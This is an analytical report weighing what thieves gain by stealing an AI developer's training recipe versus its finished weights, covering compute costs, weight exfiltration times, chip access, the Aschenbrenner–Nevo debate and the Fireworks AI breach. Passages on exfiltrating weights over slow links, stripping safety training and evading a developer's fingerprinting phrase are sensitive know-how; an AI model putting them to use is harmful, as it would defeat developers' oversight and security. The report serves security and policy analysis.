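A thief will find it harder to skip post-training development if the developer stopped before pretraining, because nobody has yet found the right settings for the planned base model. RL took about 1.4 million chip-hours across the Olmo 3 project. About 1.3 million of those (91% to 93%) went to development, which is 19% of all the project's development compute. A thief who had to repeat all of this RL development, but nothing else, would have an *s* of about 0.8. The developer will have tried many of its RL methods on older models, though, and some of those results should carry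 over.

For a capable team with complete files, an *s* between 0.5 and 0.9 seems reasonable, though the evidence is thin. If we use OpenAI's company-wide figures and assume between zero and one wasted run, rebuilding would cost roughly $1 billion to $3 billion, compared with $5 billion without the theft. If a single model's experiments cost $1.5 billion, rebuilding would cost about $0.65 billion to $1.75 billion, compared with $2 billion.

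### How long the final run takes

Suppose the planned model needs 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, has a top speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP a second for this kind of work. At 40% utilisation, close to what the Olmo 3 team achieved, it delivers 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>. With 100,000 such chips:

5 × 10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (100,000 × 4 × 10<sup>14</sup>) = 12.5 million seconds, or about 145 days

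With 20,000 chips, the same run takes about two years. Poor training code makes things worse, as the table shows.

| Chips | Time at 40% utilisation | Time at 20% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 2 years | 4 years |
| 50,000 | 289 days | 579 days |
| 100,000 | 145 days | 289 days |
| 200,000 | 72 days | 145 days |

The run uses about 350 million chip-hours at the higher utilisation, regardless of how many chips are used. At $2 per chip-hour, it costs about $0.7 billion, somewhat more than the $0.5 billion used for *F* above.

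This example is only illustrative, because there is no public compute estimate for the closed frontier models of 2026. At this speed, 100,000 chips running for 165 days would perform 5.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is near the top of the range for GPT-4.5. Newer models may well have used more.

The two-year run wouldn't be worth starting. Epoch AI estimates that developers do better to start later than to train for more than about nine months, because methods and chips improve so quickly. It assumes that each year algorithms become 3 times as efficient and chips deliver 1.35 times as much computing power for the same money. At those rates, an attacker who waited a year and then spent the same amount on chips could complete the training in about 180 days, if they could get the newer methods and hardware. They would finish about six months before someone who had started at once on 20,000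 chips. An attacker with few chips would therefore have to aim for a smaller model, find more chips or wait.

### Preparation and post-training

The thief also has to prepare for training. If the stolen files include instructions for assembling the training data but not the text itself, the thief must collect and clean trillions of tokens. Code the developer wrote for its own cluster may need a lot of changes to run well on another. A thief without the chips must buy or rent them, which could easily take longer than any other preparation.

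No good measurement exists of how long rebuilding takes with stolen files, but a few teams have done similar work without them. Epoch AI notes that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. They had limited public information and worked out much of the method themselves. Several companies released their own reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first. Kyutai took nine months to build Moshi, including the research. A thief with working code and chips on hand should need perhaps two or three months to prepare, less than these teams needed in total.

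Post-training adds more time. In the Olmo 3 project, it took about a fifth as long as pretraining, which would mean about four weeks after a 145-day run. Even small tasks can overrun. Ettinger and colleagues compared learning rates for one stage, in which the model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. This needed about 18 hours of computing but took several days because their cluster kept having problems.

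An attacker with 100,000 chips might have a finished model eight or nine months after the theft. Training would take more than half of that time, and stolen know-how can't shorten it beyond what the recipe's own efficiency allows. A failed run could add up to five more months. If the attacker had stolen finished weights instead, copying the file would have replaced nearly all of this work.

### Who has enough chips

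Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how many chips the five leading American developers could use at the end of 2025, measured in H100 equivalents. OpenAI had about 1.74 million, Google DeepMind 1.58 million, Anthropic 1.19 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 615,000. The estimates have wide margins of error, and the true number for Google DeepMind could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million. Any of the five could find 100,000 chips for a large training run, although they also need many of their chips to serve customers, which took about half of OpenAI's compute in 2025.

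Epoch AI estimates that these five companies together probably had access to less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest includes chips that Google and Meta use for other purposes, such as cloud services and recommending content. But many owners hold this remaining compute, and an attacker would have to gather a large amount of it in one place or connect several sites.

Smaller developers are far from being able to afford the $700 million run. MiniMax's entire R&D compute spending for a year would have paid for about a fifth of it, and Z.ai's for less than a third. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the two combined. Chinese companies also face American export controls on advanced chips, though some could rent computing abroad or smuggle chips in.

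So a stolen recipe for a very large model is mainly useful to a big technology company or a government that can assemble the hardware. Others might steal it too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues point out that a thief without enough compute, data or engineers could sell the know-how or pass it to someone better equipped.

### When the attacker already has a base model

Rebuilding costs far less if the dangerous ability comes from post-training and the attacker already has a suitable base model. The attacker doesn't have to steal one, since several companies publish the weights of theirs. DeepSeek provides the best-documented example of how cheap post-training can be. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) both break down the company's training costs, assuming that an H800 chip, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips, rents for $2 an hour.

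| Model and stage | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| V3: pretraining | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| V3: learning to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $238,000 |
| V3: post-training | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1-Zero: RL on the V3 base model | 101,000 | $202,000 |
| R1: creating example answers | 5,000 | $10,000 |
| R1: training | 41,000 | $82,000 |

V3 cost $5.576 million in total and R1 another $294,000, about 5% as much. R1's two training jobs ran on 512 chips for less than twelve days combined. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, V3 scored 39.2% and R1 scored 79.8%. V3's rating on a competitive programming site was 1,134, and R1's was 2,029. The gain was much smaller on a test of practical software engineering, from 42.0% to 49.2%, and DeepSeek said it had little RL data for that kind of work. Cheap post-training can greatly improve a model's abilities, but so far mostly where a developer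 has many tasks whose answers a computer can check.

The V3 figure is plausible for what it covers. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) used standard formulas to predict that training a model of that size would take about 2.5 million chip-hours, close to the 2.8 million that DeepSeek reported. DeepSeek also said that no failure during the run forced the team to go back to an earlier checkpoint, which means the run's *r* in the cost model was close to zero.

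But $5.6 million is only *F*. DeepSeek explicitly excluded earlier research and experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. The R1 costs also leave out trials on a smaller model with 30 billion weights, which gave the team the confidence to train the large one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite outside estimates that DeepSeek had spent well over $500 million on hardware, with total spending on servers of around $1.6 billion. These totals aren't directly comparable with the rent for one training run, because a company uses its chips for years and for many projects, but they do mean that another company couldn't have set itself up to make V3 and R1 from nothing for $6 million.

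DeepSeek hasn't published the cost of R1's experiments, but the Olmo 3 data allow a guess. If the final runs were 7% to 9% of the total, as they were for RL in that project, the whole effort cost $3 million to $4 million. A perfect recipe would have saved a thief all of that except the $294,000 for the final runs. A government could easily afford the full amount, so the theft would mainly save it time, but a small group might be unable to make the attempt without the recipe.

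Some versions cost even less. *Rethinking RL for LLM Reasoning* (2026) lists the costs of several small projects, including DeepScaleR, which applied RL to a small DeepSeek-based model for about $4,500. DeepScaleR's results don't show what a frontier model would learn from the same training, but almost anyone could pay for an experiment of that size.

### Why the cheap case may not stay cheap

RL is expensive mainly because the model must write so many answers to learn from. Morrison and colleagues found that, for Olmo 3's larger reasoning model, writing answers took 87% of the energy used in post-training after the initial fine-tuning. The answers averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the chips that adjusted the weights spent about three quarters of their time waiting for the next batch. Transcripts could be much longer, possibly by orders of magnitude, for tasks in which the model uses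 software and reacts to the results. R1's $294,000 is therefore likely to be far too low an estimate if the dangerous ability is breaking into computer systems.

Frontier developers have also been increasing post-training very quickly. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), most language models before late 2024 used about 100 times more compute for pretraining than for post-training. New reasoning methods then let developers reach the same performance with roughly a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch's example, developers could match a model that would have cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train by spending $20 million on pretraining and the same $2 million on post-training.

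That made post-training an obvious place to spend more. The same article cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months, but not for much more than a year. Starting from $2 million, two such increases would bring the cost to $200 million. Post-training would then cost as much as a large pretraining run did, and an attacker would need a big cluster for it too.

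The experiments also became more expensive. Epoch AI thinks OpenAI probably spent less compute on GPT-5's final training than on GPT-4.5's, but more on developing it overall. If so, the recipe for a model that relies on post-training could save a thief a lot of research even when the final run is fairly cheap.

The attacker's base model limits the result in any case. DeepSeek fine-tuned several smaller public models on the same 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning problems that R1 had helped to solve. A model with 32 billion weights scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, while one with 1.5 billion scored 28.9%. These models learned by imitating a finished model's answers, which an attacker can't do when the planned model doesn't exist. But a weak base model would presumably limit RL as well.

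A post-training recipe is therefore most dangerous when a public base model is nearly as good as the developer's own. If the developer has a much stronger unreleased base model, the thief also needs its weights or has to pay for pretraining. Someone who had stolen only the plans for the RL runs that OpenAI held back in August 2026 would have had to try them on a model other than Astra and find new settings for it, without knowing whether that model could learn the same things.

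## How does rebuilding compare with stealing finished weights?

Stealing a finished model's weights and running them takes far less money and time than rebuilding the model from its recipe. The thief has to get a large file out of the developer's systems and find enough chips to run the model, but doesn't need experiments or a training run. Some attackers may still prefer the recipe, because they can use it to build other models later.

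### Moving and running the file

Suppose the model has one trillion weights and the developer stores each of them in one byte. The file is then one terabyte, small enough for a portable drive. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, the transfer takes:

8 × 10<sup>12</sup> bits ÷ 10<sup>8</sup> bits a second = 80,000 seconds, or about 22 hours

If the developer stores each weight in two bytes, the file size and transfer time both double. Either way, the transfer takes far less time than the 145 days that 100,000 chips would need for the final training run.

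A terabyte leaving a company's network in a day might attract attention, so a careful thief would probably send it more slowly. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple model to calculate that compression could cut such a transfer from months to days.

The thief then has to load the weights onto chips. The weights alone fill 13 H100s, which have 80 gigabytes of memory each. Two servers with eight chips each would hold the model and leave some room for the text it is processing. At $2 per chip-hour, the 16 chips cost $32 an hour, or about $280,000 for a year of continuous use. The 145-day training run costs about $0.7 billion, roughly 2,500 times as much as that year of use.

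A criminal gang or a small company could rent 16 chips. Export controls that make it hard to assemble a huge cluster do much less to stop someone from getting two servers.

A thief also escapes the developer's supervision. The developer of a closed model can watch customers for misuse and ban their accounts, but someone with the weights can run the model in private and retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests. People can already do both with open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights. Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, calls the safeguards on such models "effectively meaningless" in CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. A thief who rebuilds the model from its recipe has the same freedom, since they can leave out the safety training.

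### Four attackers who want the same model

The table compares what four attackers would need. The costs leave out the theft itself and assume that the experiments for one model cost $1.5 billion and its final training run cost $0.5 billion. The entry for the recipe assumes that the developer stopped before training, so nobody has tried the recipe at full size. An attacker can steal the weights only if the developer has finished the model.

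| What the attacker has | Money | Chips | Time to first use | Skill | Certainty of success | What they can do next |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | About $2 billion | About 100,000 for months | Eight or nine months, plus the research | A full research team | Low, since the ability may never appear | Build more models with the know-how they gained |
| The recipe | $0.65 billion to $1.75 billion | About 100,000 for months | Eight or nine months, longer if a run fails | Engineers who can run a very large cluster | Moderate | Train later models, improve their own, or sell the recipe |
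| The weights | Under $1 million for a year of modest use | About 16 | Days once they have the file | A small team that can run large models | High, since the developer has seen what the model can do | Run copies, remove safeguards, retrain the model, or produce training data with it |
| Both | The same for modest use | About 16, and many more for new models | Days once they have the file | A small team for use, a larger one for development | High | Improve the stolen model and build its successor |

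On these figures, stealing the recipe saves an attacker at most about two thirds of the cost, while stealing the weights saves more than 99.9%. The recipe also doesn't greatly reduce the number of chips the attacker needs, unless its methods are far more efficient than the attacker's own. The attacker can also be more confident about what stolen weights can do, because the developer's tests may already have shown it and the attacker can check by using the model.

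A developer that stops before training denies attackers the two cheapest ways to get the planned model. An attacker could still combine the new recipe with stolen weights from one of the developer's older models. If the planned model is that older model with more reinforcement learning, the attacker can start from the stolen weights and skip pretraining. If the developer planned to pretrain a new base model, the older weights help much less. The older model could generate some of the training data, but the attacker would still have to pay for the pretraining run.

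### What remains useful after the theft

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues describe the difference as one between using AI and being able to build it. They write that weights give a thief "immediate, deployable capability". A thief who steals an algorithmic insight has nothing to run, but can apply it to one model after another and adapt it to their own chips. Their example is someone who learned the core of reinforcement learning from human feedback before its inventors published it. That person wouldn't have had a model, but could have made every language model they trained afterwards much more useful.

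Stolen weights fall behind newer models quite quickly. According to the same paper, the compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year. Combined with the threefold yearly gain from better algorithms, that makes effective compute grow about 15-fold a year. Insights also lose value, some within a few weeks as other people discover them, though some might stay valuable for years.

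The usefulness of an insight also depends on who has it. A recipe for a frontier model is of little use to a group that can't carry it out, unless the group sells the recipe or uses part of it to fix a weakness in a model it already has.

Selling a recipe could be difficult, especially if nobody has trained the model. A seller of weights can let buyers question the model before they pay, but a seller of an untested recipe has no model to show them. If the seller explains the methods to prove their worth, the buyer may no longer need to pay. The most likely buyers are large companies and governments that can judge a recipe from a partial description and afford the loss if it fails.

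Stolen weights can also help a thief build models. A company that trains on the answers of a rival's model, as MiniMax reportedly did with Claude's, can lose its access at any time. A thief with the model's weights could produce as many answers as their chips allow, and the developer couldn't stop them. They could also continue the model's training with their own methods. But they wouldn't have the developer's knowledge of how to make a better base model.

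### Weights without the architecture

A file of weights usually consists of many labelled tables of numbers. These tables reveal much about the network, including how many layers it has and how wide they are. But some parts of an architecture have no weights, such as the fixed mathematical functions applied inside each layer. In a mixture-of-experts model, the file shows how many experts there are but may not show how many of them process each token. The thief also needs the tokenizer, which converts text into the numbered tokens the model uses and converts tokens back into text.

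Banerjee writes in *Why Steal Model Weights?* that a thief learns the architecture from the weights but not much else. Sella Nevo, who led RAND's 2024 study of weight security, is more cautious. He told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, that the weights don't always reveal the exact architecture, though he considers this a minor obstacle compared with producing the weights.

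Missing design details are probably a minor obstacle if the model has a fairly standard design. Most developers start from published architectures, so each missing detail has only a few likely answers, and a skilled team could test which ones let the model predict ordinary text well. A new type of layer would be much harder to work out, because the thief might have to reinvent it. Frontier models could include one, given Kahn's report that OpenAI used a novel method to make Astra more efficient. A nearly correct guess might also produce a model that runs but performs worse than the original, and a thief who had never used the original might not notice.

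A thief will rarely have to guess the architecture, though. Every server that runs the model needs the architecture's code as well as the weights, so someone who reaches the weights can often take both. That code doesn't include the data mixture, the order of training or the notes on failed experiments. A break-in at the servers that answer customers' questions could therefore give a thief a working model without revealing how it was trained, while one at a developer's research systems might expose everything.

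### The dispute over which asset matters more

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known argument for protecting recipes first. In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, he argued that developers need extremely strong security for algorithmic secrets years before they need it for weights. He thought stealing GPT-4 without its recipe wouldn't help China much, because GPT-4 wasn't powerful enough. But companies were already working out the methods for much more powerful systems, and a thief who learned those methods in 2024 could still use them years later.

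He estimated that American secrets could be worth as much to China as a cluster 10 to 100 times larger. By comparison, he put the effect of American export controls on chips at perhaps a threefold increase in the cost of computing. His estimate starts from a trend in which algorithms become about half an order of magnitude more efficient each year, or roughly 3.2 times. If the leader keeps all its improvements secret, its advantage is:

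advantage = 10<sup>0.5 × lead in years</sup>

| Lead | Value of the secrets |
|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.8 times the compute |
| 1 year | 3.2 times |
| 2 years | 10 times |
| 4 years | 100 times |

So Aschenbrenner's range requires a lead of two to four years. He expected such a lead because the top companies had stopped publishing their methods. Later events suggest a shorter one. Reinforcement learning was among the new methods he had in mind, and OpenAI's competitors needed only months to release their own reasoning models. CBS News reports that the Chinese company Moonshot says its open-weight model Kimi K3 performs at the frontier in some categories but trails the best American models overall. If the real lead is six months to a year, a typical set of secrets is worth about two or three times the compute, which is still a lot of money but far less than Aschenbrenner suggested.

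He also had an argument that doesn't depend on this trend. Developers were running out of good text to train on, and he expected that more compute alone would soon stop producing better models. A company without the new methods would then be unable to improve its models, however many chips it bought. If a dangerous ability depends on such a secret, the recipe could be worth more than any multiplier implies. Some competitors may also have caught up with the help of unreported leaks, in which case their speed would support his warning.

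Nevo calls weights a "culmination of many different costly prerequisites", namely compute, data, algorithms and skilled people. A thief who steals the weights gets the benefit of all four. In the interview, he cited estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. Once trained, a large language model usually cost less than half a cent per 1,000 tokens to use at the time.

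Rodriguez asked whether stolen weights would lose their value once better models appeared. Nevo replied that it depends on what the thief wants. In a competition between countries, newer models make stolen ones less valuable, although the theft might still put the thief years ahead of where they would otherwise be. But if someone can use a stolen model to do something terrible, it hardly matters that its developer has a better one a few months later.

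Nevo's position is compatible with RAND's later work on insights, which he co-wrote. That paper calls certain insights "more strategically valuable than any single model" in some respects, mainly in the context of long-term competition. Aschenbrenner also wanted strong protection for weights eventually. He most feared that China might steal a model able to do AI research by itself and immediately put copies of it to work on building better ones. Much of the disagreement is therefore about when weights need strong protection, and the situation has changed since 2024. By September 2026, OpenAI considered Astra's cyber abilities critical, so Aschenbrenner's reason for worrying less about GPT-4's weights doesn't apply to Astra's.

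Banerjee doubts that most thieves could do much with stolen weights. They couldn't make money by selling public access to the model, because its developer has more chips and can serve customers more cheaply. The developer might also catch them if it had trained the model to give a recognisable answer to a secret phrase, because it could then try the phrase on any suspicious service. Another country might pay more than $100 million for the weights, but Banerjee is sceptical of that too, because free open-weight models may be only a couple of months behind.

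These are good reasons to think that selling access to a stolen model would be a poor business, but they apply much less to a model that its developer held back because it was dangerous. Banerjee accepts that a thief could remove the safeguards and use the model for surveillance or weapons development. If no open-weight model has the dangerous ability, the stolen weights are valuable because they are a couple of months ahead. The secret phrase wouldn't help against a thief who never lets outsiders use the model.

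Banerjee also makes an exception for unreleased models that speed up AI research, and gives the example of one that makes research five times faster. A country that was behind could use it to catch up. The real gain would probably be smaller than fivefold, since most of the compute for AI research goes into experiments, which would still have to wait for chips. A model trained on its developer's internal documents could be even more useful, because the thief might be able to get the developer's secrets out of it just by asking, and so recover part of the recipe from the weights.

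Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a different reason why weights might lose value. Developers can often get better results by letting a model do more computing on each task, a process called inference scaling. As a rule of thumb, he suggests:

effective orders of magnitude = orders of magnitude of pretraining + 0.7 × orders of magnitude of inference

Ord imagines that training stays at the level of GPT-4 while inference grows a hundredfold. That growth is two orders of magnitude, which counts as 1.4 orders of magnitude of pretraining, or about 25 times more. None of this improvement is in the weights, so someone who steals them would avoid only the cost of training a GPT-4-level model, which falls about fourfold a year, and would still have to pay for the extra inference. For anyone using the model as widely as a leading company does, the extra inference would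 cost much more than the training.

Inference costs are a much smaller obstacle for someone with a narrow aim. At Nevo's figure of half a cent per 1,000 tokens, a task that takes 10,000 tokens costs 5 cents. With a hundred times more inference it costs $5, and with ten thousand times more, $500. Such costs could make replacing a commercial service with millions of users too expensive, but an attacker who wants to break into a few dozen companies could easily pay them.

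High inference costs don't make the recipe a better thing to steal than the weights, either, because someone who rebuilds the model has to pay them on top of the cost of training. But they do make know-how about inference more valuable. Ord points out that many inference-scaling techniques stop helping beyond a certain point, and that getting further takes researchers a lot of work. A thief who has the weights but not the developer's scaffolding may therefore get much less out of the model than the developer does.

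Developers can also use the extra inference during training. A model works on problems at length, and the developer trains it or its successor on the best results, so some of the improvement ends up in the weights. Ord considers the effects of this on governance more ambiguous. Reinforcement learning on long tasks works in a similar way, and developers have greatly increased the compute they use for it. A frontier model's weights in 2026 therefore probably account for more of its total value than Ord's GPT-4 scenario implies.

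Nevo's argument seems strongest where the fear is misuse of a dangerous model. Once such a model exists, protecting its weights is more urgent than protecting the recipe, because a small group could use the weights within days. Recipes matter more in competition between large companies or states, which can afford to train one model after another.

### What is known about actual thefts

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, nobody had publicly confirmed a theft of model weights by December 2025. A Reuters story by Alper from the end of September 2026, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, still described the known cases as few. It reported that Ro Khanna, a Democratic congressman, had asked OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI for data on any attempts by China or other hostile actors to access their weights. Khanna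 warned that China could erase the American lead in AI with a single click.

In October, criminals broke into Fireworks AI, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two incidents. Fireworks discovered the first on 6 October and attributed it to a well-known criminal group seeking money. On 23 October, attackers compromised an outside cloud provider that hosted the company's research machines, and a day later they used it to reach those machines. They gained access to billing records, datasets and "other AI-related data".

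The other data apparently included weights. Inc. Russia reports that in its statement of 9 November, Fireworks listed model weights and datasets among the compromised information. Seyfferth's *Fireworks AI meldet den zweiten Hackerangriff binnen Wochen* (2026) also mentions weights. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks*, which relies on Bloomberg, says that the earlier break-in exposed some "partially created" models.

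It isn't clear whose weights these were. Fireworks specialises in open models, so the files may have been customers' adapted versions of models that anyone can download. That would still be a theft of weights, but very different from losing a secret frontier model. The clearest example of what the attackers did next is a malicious extension for Cursor, a programming tool, which Inc. Russia reports they published using stolen login details. The incident shows that weights and training data can be stored on the same research machines, so one break-in exposes both.

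Companies have reported far more cases of competitors copying models from their answers than of competitors stealing weights. OpenAI and Anthropic have accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek and Moonshot, of training on the output of American models. In a joint report published in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) concluded that much of China's apparent progress in AI rests on capabilities extracted this way. If so, Chinese developers have learned a lot from American models without stealing their weights.

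The public record probably misses some thefts. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris about the SolarWinds attack, in which hackers, apparently working for Russian intelligence, used a routine software update to plant a backdoor in 18,000 organisations. They spied on more than 200 of them, including Microsoft and several American government departments, and had access for about 14 months before anyone caught them. Even afterwards, outsiders couldn't establish exactly what the hackers had copied, partly because companies tend to play down their losses.

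## Can an attacker rely on a recipe that was never run at full scale?

If a developer stops before the final training run, its files contain only a forecast of how the planned model would turn out. A thief has to pay for the run to find out whether the forecast is right. Developers have become good at forecasting how well a large model will predict text, but they are much worse at forecasting whether it will have a particular ability, which is what matters to an attacker who wants a dangerous model.

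### Extending a curve from small runs

Most forecasts start from the loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. At each point in a text, the model assigns a probability to the token that comes next. The loss is the average of the negative logarithms of these probabilities, so lower is better. A loss of 2.19 means that the model typically gives the right token a probability of about 11%.

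As compute grows, the loss tends to fall along a smooth curve:

L(C) = c + a × C<sup>−b</sup>

Here C is compute, and c is a floor that the curve can't go below with any amount of compute, because text is partly unpredictable. a sets how far above the floor the curve starts, and b sets how fast it falls.

Suppose a developer plans a run of 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, and its researchers first do three trial runs, each ten times larger than the last.

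| Compute (FLOP) | Loss | |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> | 2.70 | Measured |
| 5 × 10<sup>22</sup> | 2.40 | Measured |
| 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.19 | Measured |
| 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 2.04 | Forecast |
| 5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 1.94 | Forecast |
| 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 1.87 | Forecast for the final run |

The first tenfold increase lowered the loss by 0.30 and the second by 0.21, which is 0.7 times as much. On a curve of this shape, every further tenfold increase brings 0.7 times the previous gain. The next three gains are therefore about 0.147, 0.103 and 0.072, and together they lower the loss from 2.19 to about 1.87. The floor is 1.70 and b is about 0.155. This value of b is realistic, since *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) gives 0.154 in its survey of published curves.

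The largest trial uses a thousandth of the final run's compute, so it costs about $0.7 million if the final run costs $0.7 billion. But small errors in the trials lead to larger errors in the forecast. If the third trial had given a loss of 2.20 instead of 2.19, the same calculation would forecast 1.92, which the original curve reaches with less than a fifth of the final run's compute. The choice of formula matters even more. A curve without a floor, drawn through the last two trials, forecasts 1.66, which is below the original curve's floor of 1.70.

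Real teams fit their curves to many more runs, which reduces the noise. Even so, *Conformalized Scaling Laws*, by Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, found in a simulation that the usual confidence intervals are too narrow beyond the range of compute the trials cover. The error bars in stolen files may therefore understate the uncertainty about a full-scale run.

### Forecasts that came true

These forecasts can be accurate even when they are based on models trained with far less compute. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes a curve fitted to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training started, without using any partial results, and accurately predicted the model's final loss on the company's own code.

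The best recent evidence comes from Marin, an open project that began at Stanford and publishes its forecasts before its runs finish. According to Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, the page for one of its models, the team predicted the final loss of a run of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to within 0.2%, using 300 times less compute than the run. Hall (2026), in *Marin 535B-A23B launch note*, adds that a later model with 129 billion weights came within 1% of its forecast. But on the example curve, a loss just 1% above the forecast is what the same recipe would give with half the compute, and a miss of 0.2% is equivalent to about 13% less compute.

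In August 2026 the project began training a model with 535 billion weights. In *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026), Open Athena, the organisation behind Marin, announced a public forecast of the model's final score on a standard benchmark. In early September, Hall wrote that the run was matching the team's predictions. Pretraining finished on 5 November, according to Dial's *Architecture Decisions for Marin 535B-A23B* (2026). During the run, the team updated the data mixture and changed how it split the model across chips, so the result also depends on those choices. The planned compute was about 2.7 × 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, according to Huxiu's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). The run in the table above is about 185 times larger.

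Forecasts for reinforcement learning cover a much shorter distance. The team behind *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* used an S-shaped curve:

R(C) = R<sub>0</sub> + (A − R<sub>0</sub>) ÷ (1 + (C<sub>mid</sub> ÷ C)<sup>B</sup>)

R is the share of problems the model solves, R<sub>0</sub> is that share at the start, and A is the ceiling it approaches. C<sub>mid</sub> is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B sets how steeply R rises. The researchers fitted the curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of a run, and it closely matched the rest, up to 100,000. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) also reports that forecasts up to twice the compute were reliable in mathematics but more variable in coding and planning.

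Such a forecast needs the first part of the RL run, so nobody can estimate the planned model's ceiling this way if the developer stopped before pretraining.

### Methods that do better or worse as models grow

Small trials can also favour the wrong method. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compared the transformer with the LSTM, an older network design. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute to reach a fairly poor loss and 29 times less to reach a better one. The researchers extrapolate that, at the scale of 2023 models, switching from LSTMs to early transformers cut the compute needed by a factor of about 350.

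This happens when two methods have different exponents. Suppose the gap between the loss and its floor is C<sup>−0.10</sup> with method X and 1.2 × C<sup>−0.15</sup> with method Y, where C is compute measured in small trial runs. Y does worse than X below about 38 units, so a team that tests only at that scale will drop it. But at 100,000 units, the gap is 0.32 with X and 0.21 with Y. Y can match X's result with only about 7,300 units, an efficiency multiplier of about 14. A stolen recipe could therefore leave out the method that would have worked best at full scale, or include one that stops helping there.

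Most of the methods in a recipe are probably safer than this. When Gundlach and colleagues removed several later improvements to the transformer at once, the exponent hardly changed, which suggests that these improvements are worth about the same at any scale. However, their largest model had only 29 million weights, and they didn't test data selection or RL. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* found that small batches in RL looked better early in training but fell behind later, and that some choices made training unstable only after about 4,000 chip-hours.

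Even a published scaling law can be wrong. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a law for dividing compute between a larger model and more data. Later researchers found that it gave too little to data, partly because Kaplan's team had tested such small models. The old law and its replacement work about equally well at the sizes the team tested but diverge at larger ones. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 scale, a developer following the old law would have needed 3.7 times as much compute as one following the new law.

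### Large runs that disappointed

Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth is probably the best-known example. It was to have 288 billion active weights, which are the weights a mixture-of-experts model uses for each token. Engadget's *Meta's 'Behemoth' Llama 4 model might still be months away* reports that Meta said the model beat GPT-4.5 and other leading models on several science and mathematics tests. But the company postponed its release from April 2025 to June, then to autumn or later. Fortune (2025), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that senior executives blamed the Llama 4 team for failing to make progress. According to Analytics India Magazine, the New York Times reported in July that Meta had finished training Behemoth but delayed its release because of poor internal performance.

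The reports don't establish what went wrong. Capital Brief, which also relied on the Journal, mentions "training challenges", so the problem may have been in the training run rather than the forecast. That makes Behemoth weak evidence against scaling laws. But Meta reportedly ended up with a model it didn't want to release, even though it had its own recipe, the people who wrote it and about $72 billion to invest that year. A thief would have fewer of these advantages.

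Some faults appear only late in a long run. While training a model with 32 billion weights, Marin had trouble with sudden jumps in the loss. The team tightened its limit on the gradients (the values used to adjust the weights) at about step 56,400. That didn't work, so they added another safeguard at about step 72,200. Short trials can easily miss a problem like this, though they do catch others. Marin trained four smaller models with about 1% of the compute of its later 535-billion-weight run. According to Huxiu, the team noticed abnormal gradients in these trials and corrected the recipe before the full run.

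A thief can also watch for trouble during the run. *Scaling with Collapse* (2025) explains that the loss curves of models of different sizes can have the same shape after rescaling. Researchers can compare an unfinished run with that shape, forecast its final loss and decide whether to continue. A thief could get the shape from stolen logs of the developer's trial models. Stopping a failing run early could save much of its cost, but a run can reach the forecast loss and still produce a model without the dangerous ability.

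### From loss to a dangerous ability

A small improvement in a model's predictions can make a big difference to what it can do. Suppose a cyberattack takes 50 steps and a single mistake ruins it. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time succeeds in about 0.5% of its attempts, while one that does so 99% of the time succeeds in about 60%. Someone who tested only the weaker model might conclude that models of this kind can't do the task.

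Marin's researchers forecast benchmark scores in two stages. They first forecast the probability that the model will assign to correct answers, because this improves smoothly with compute. They then convert that probability into a score, using a curve fitted to other models. Fitting the curve requires models that can already do the task to some extent, so the researchers couldn't fit one for a dangerous ability that no existing model has.

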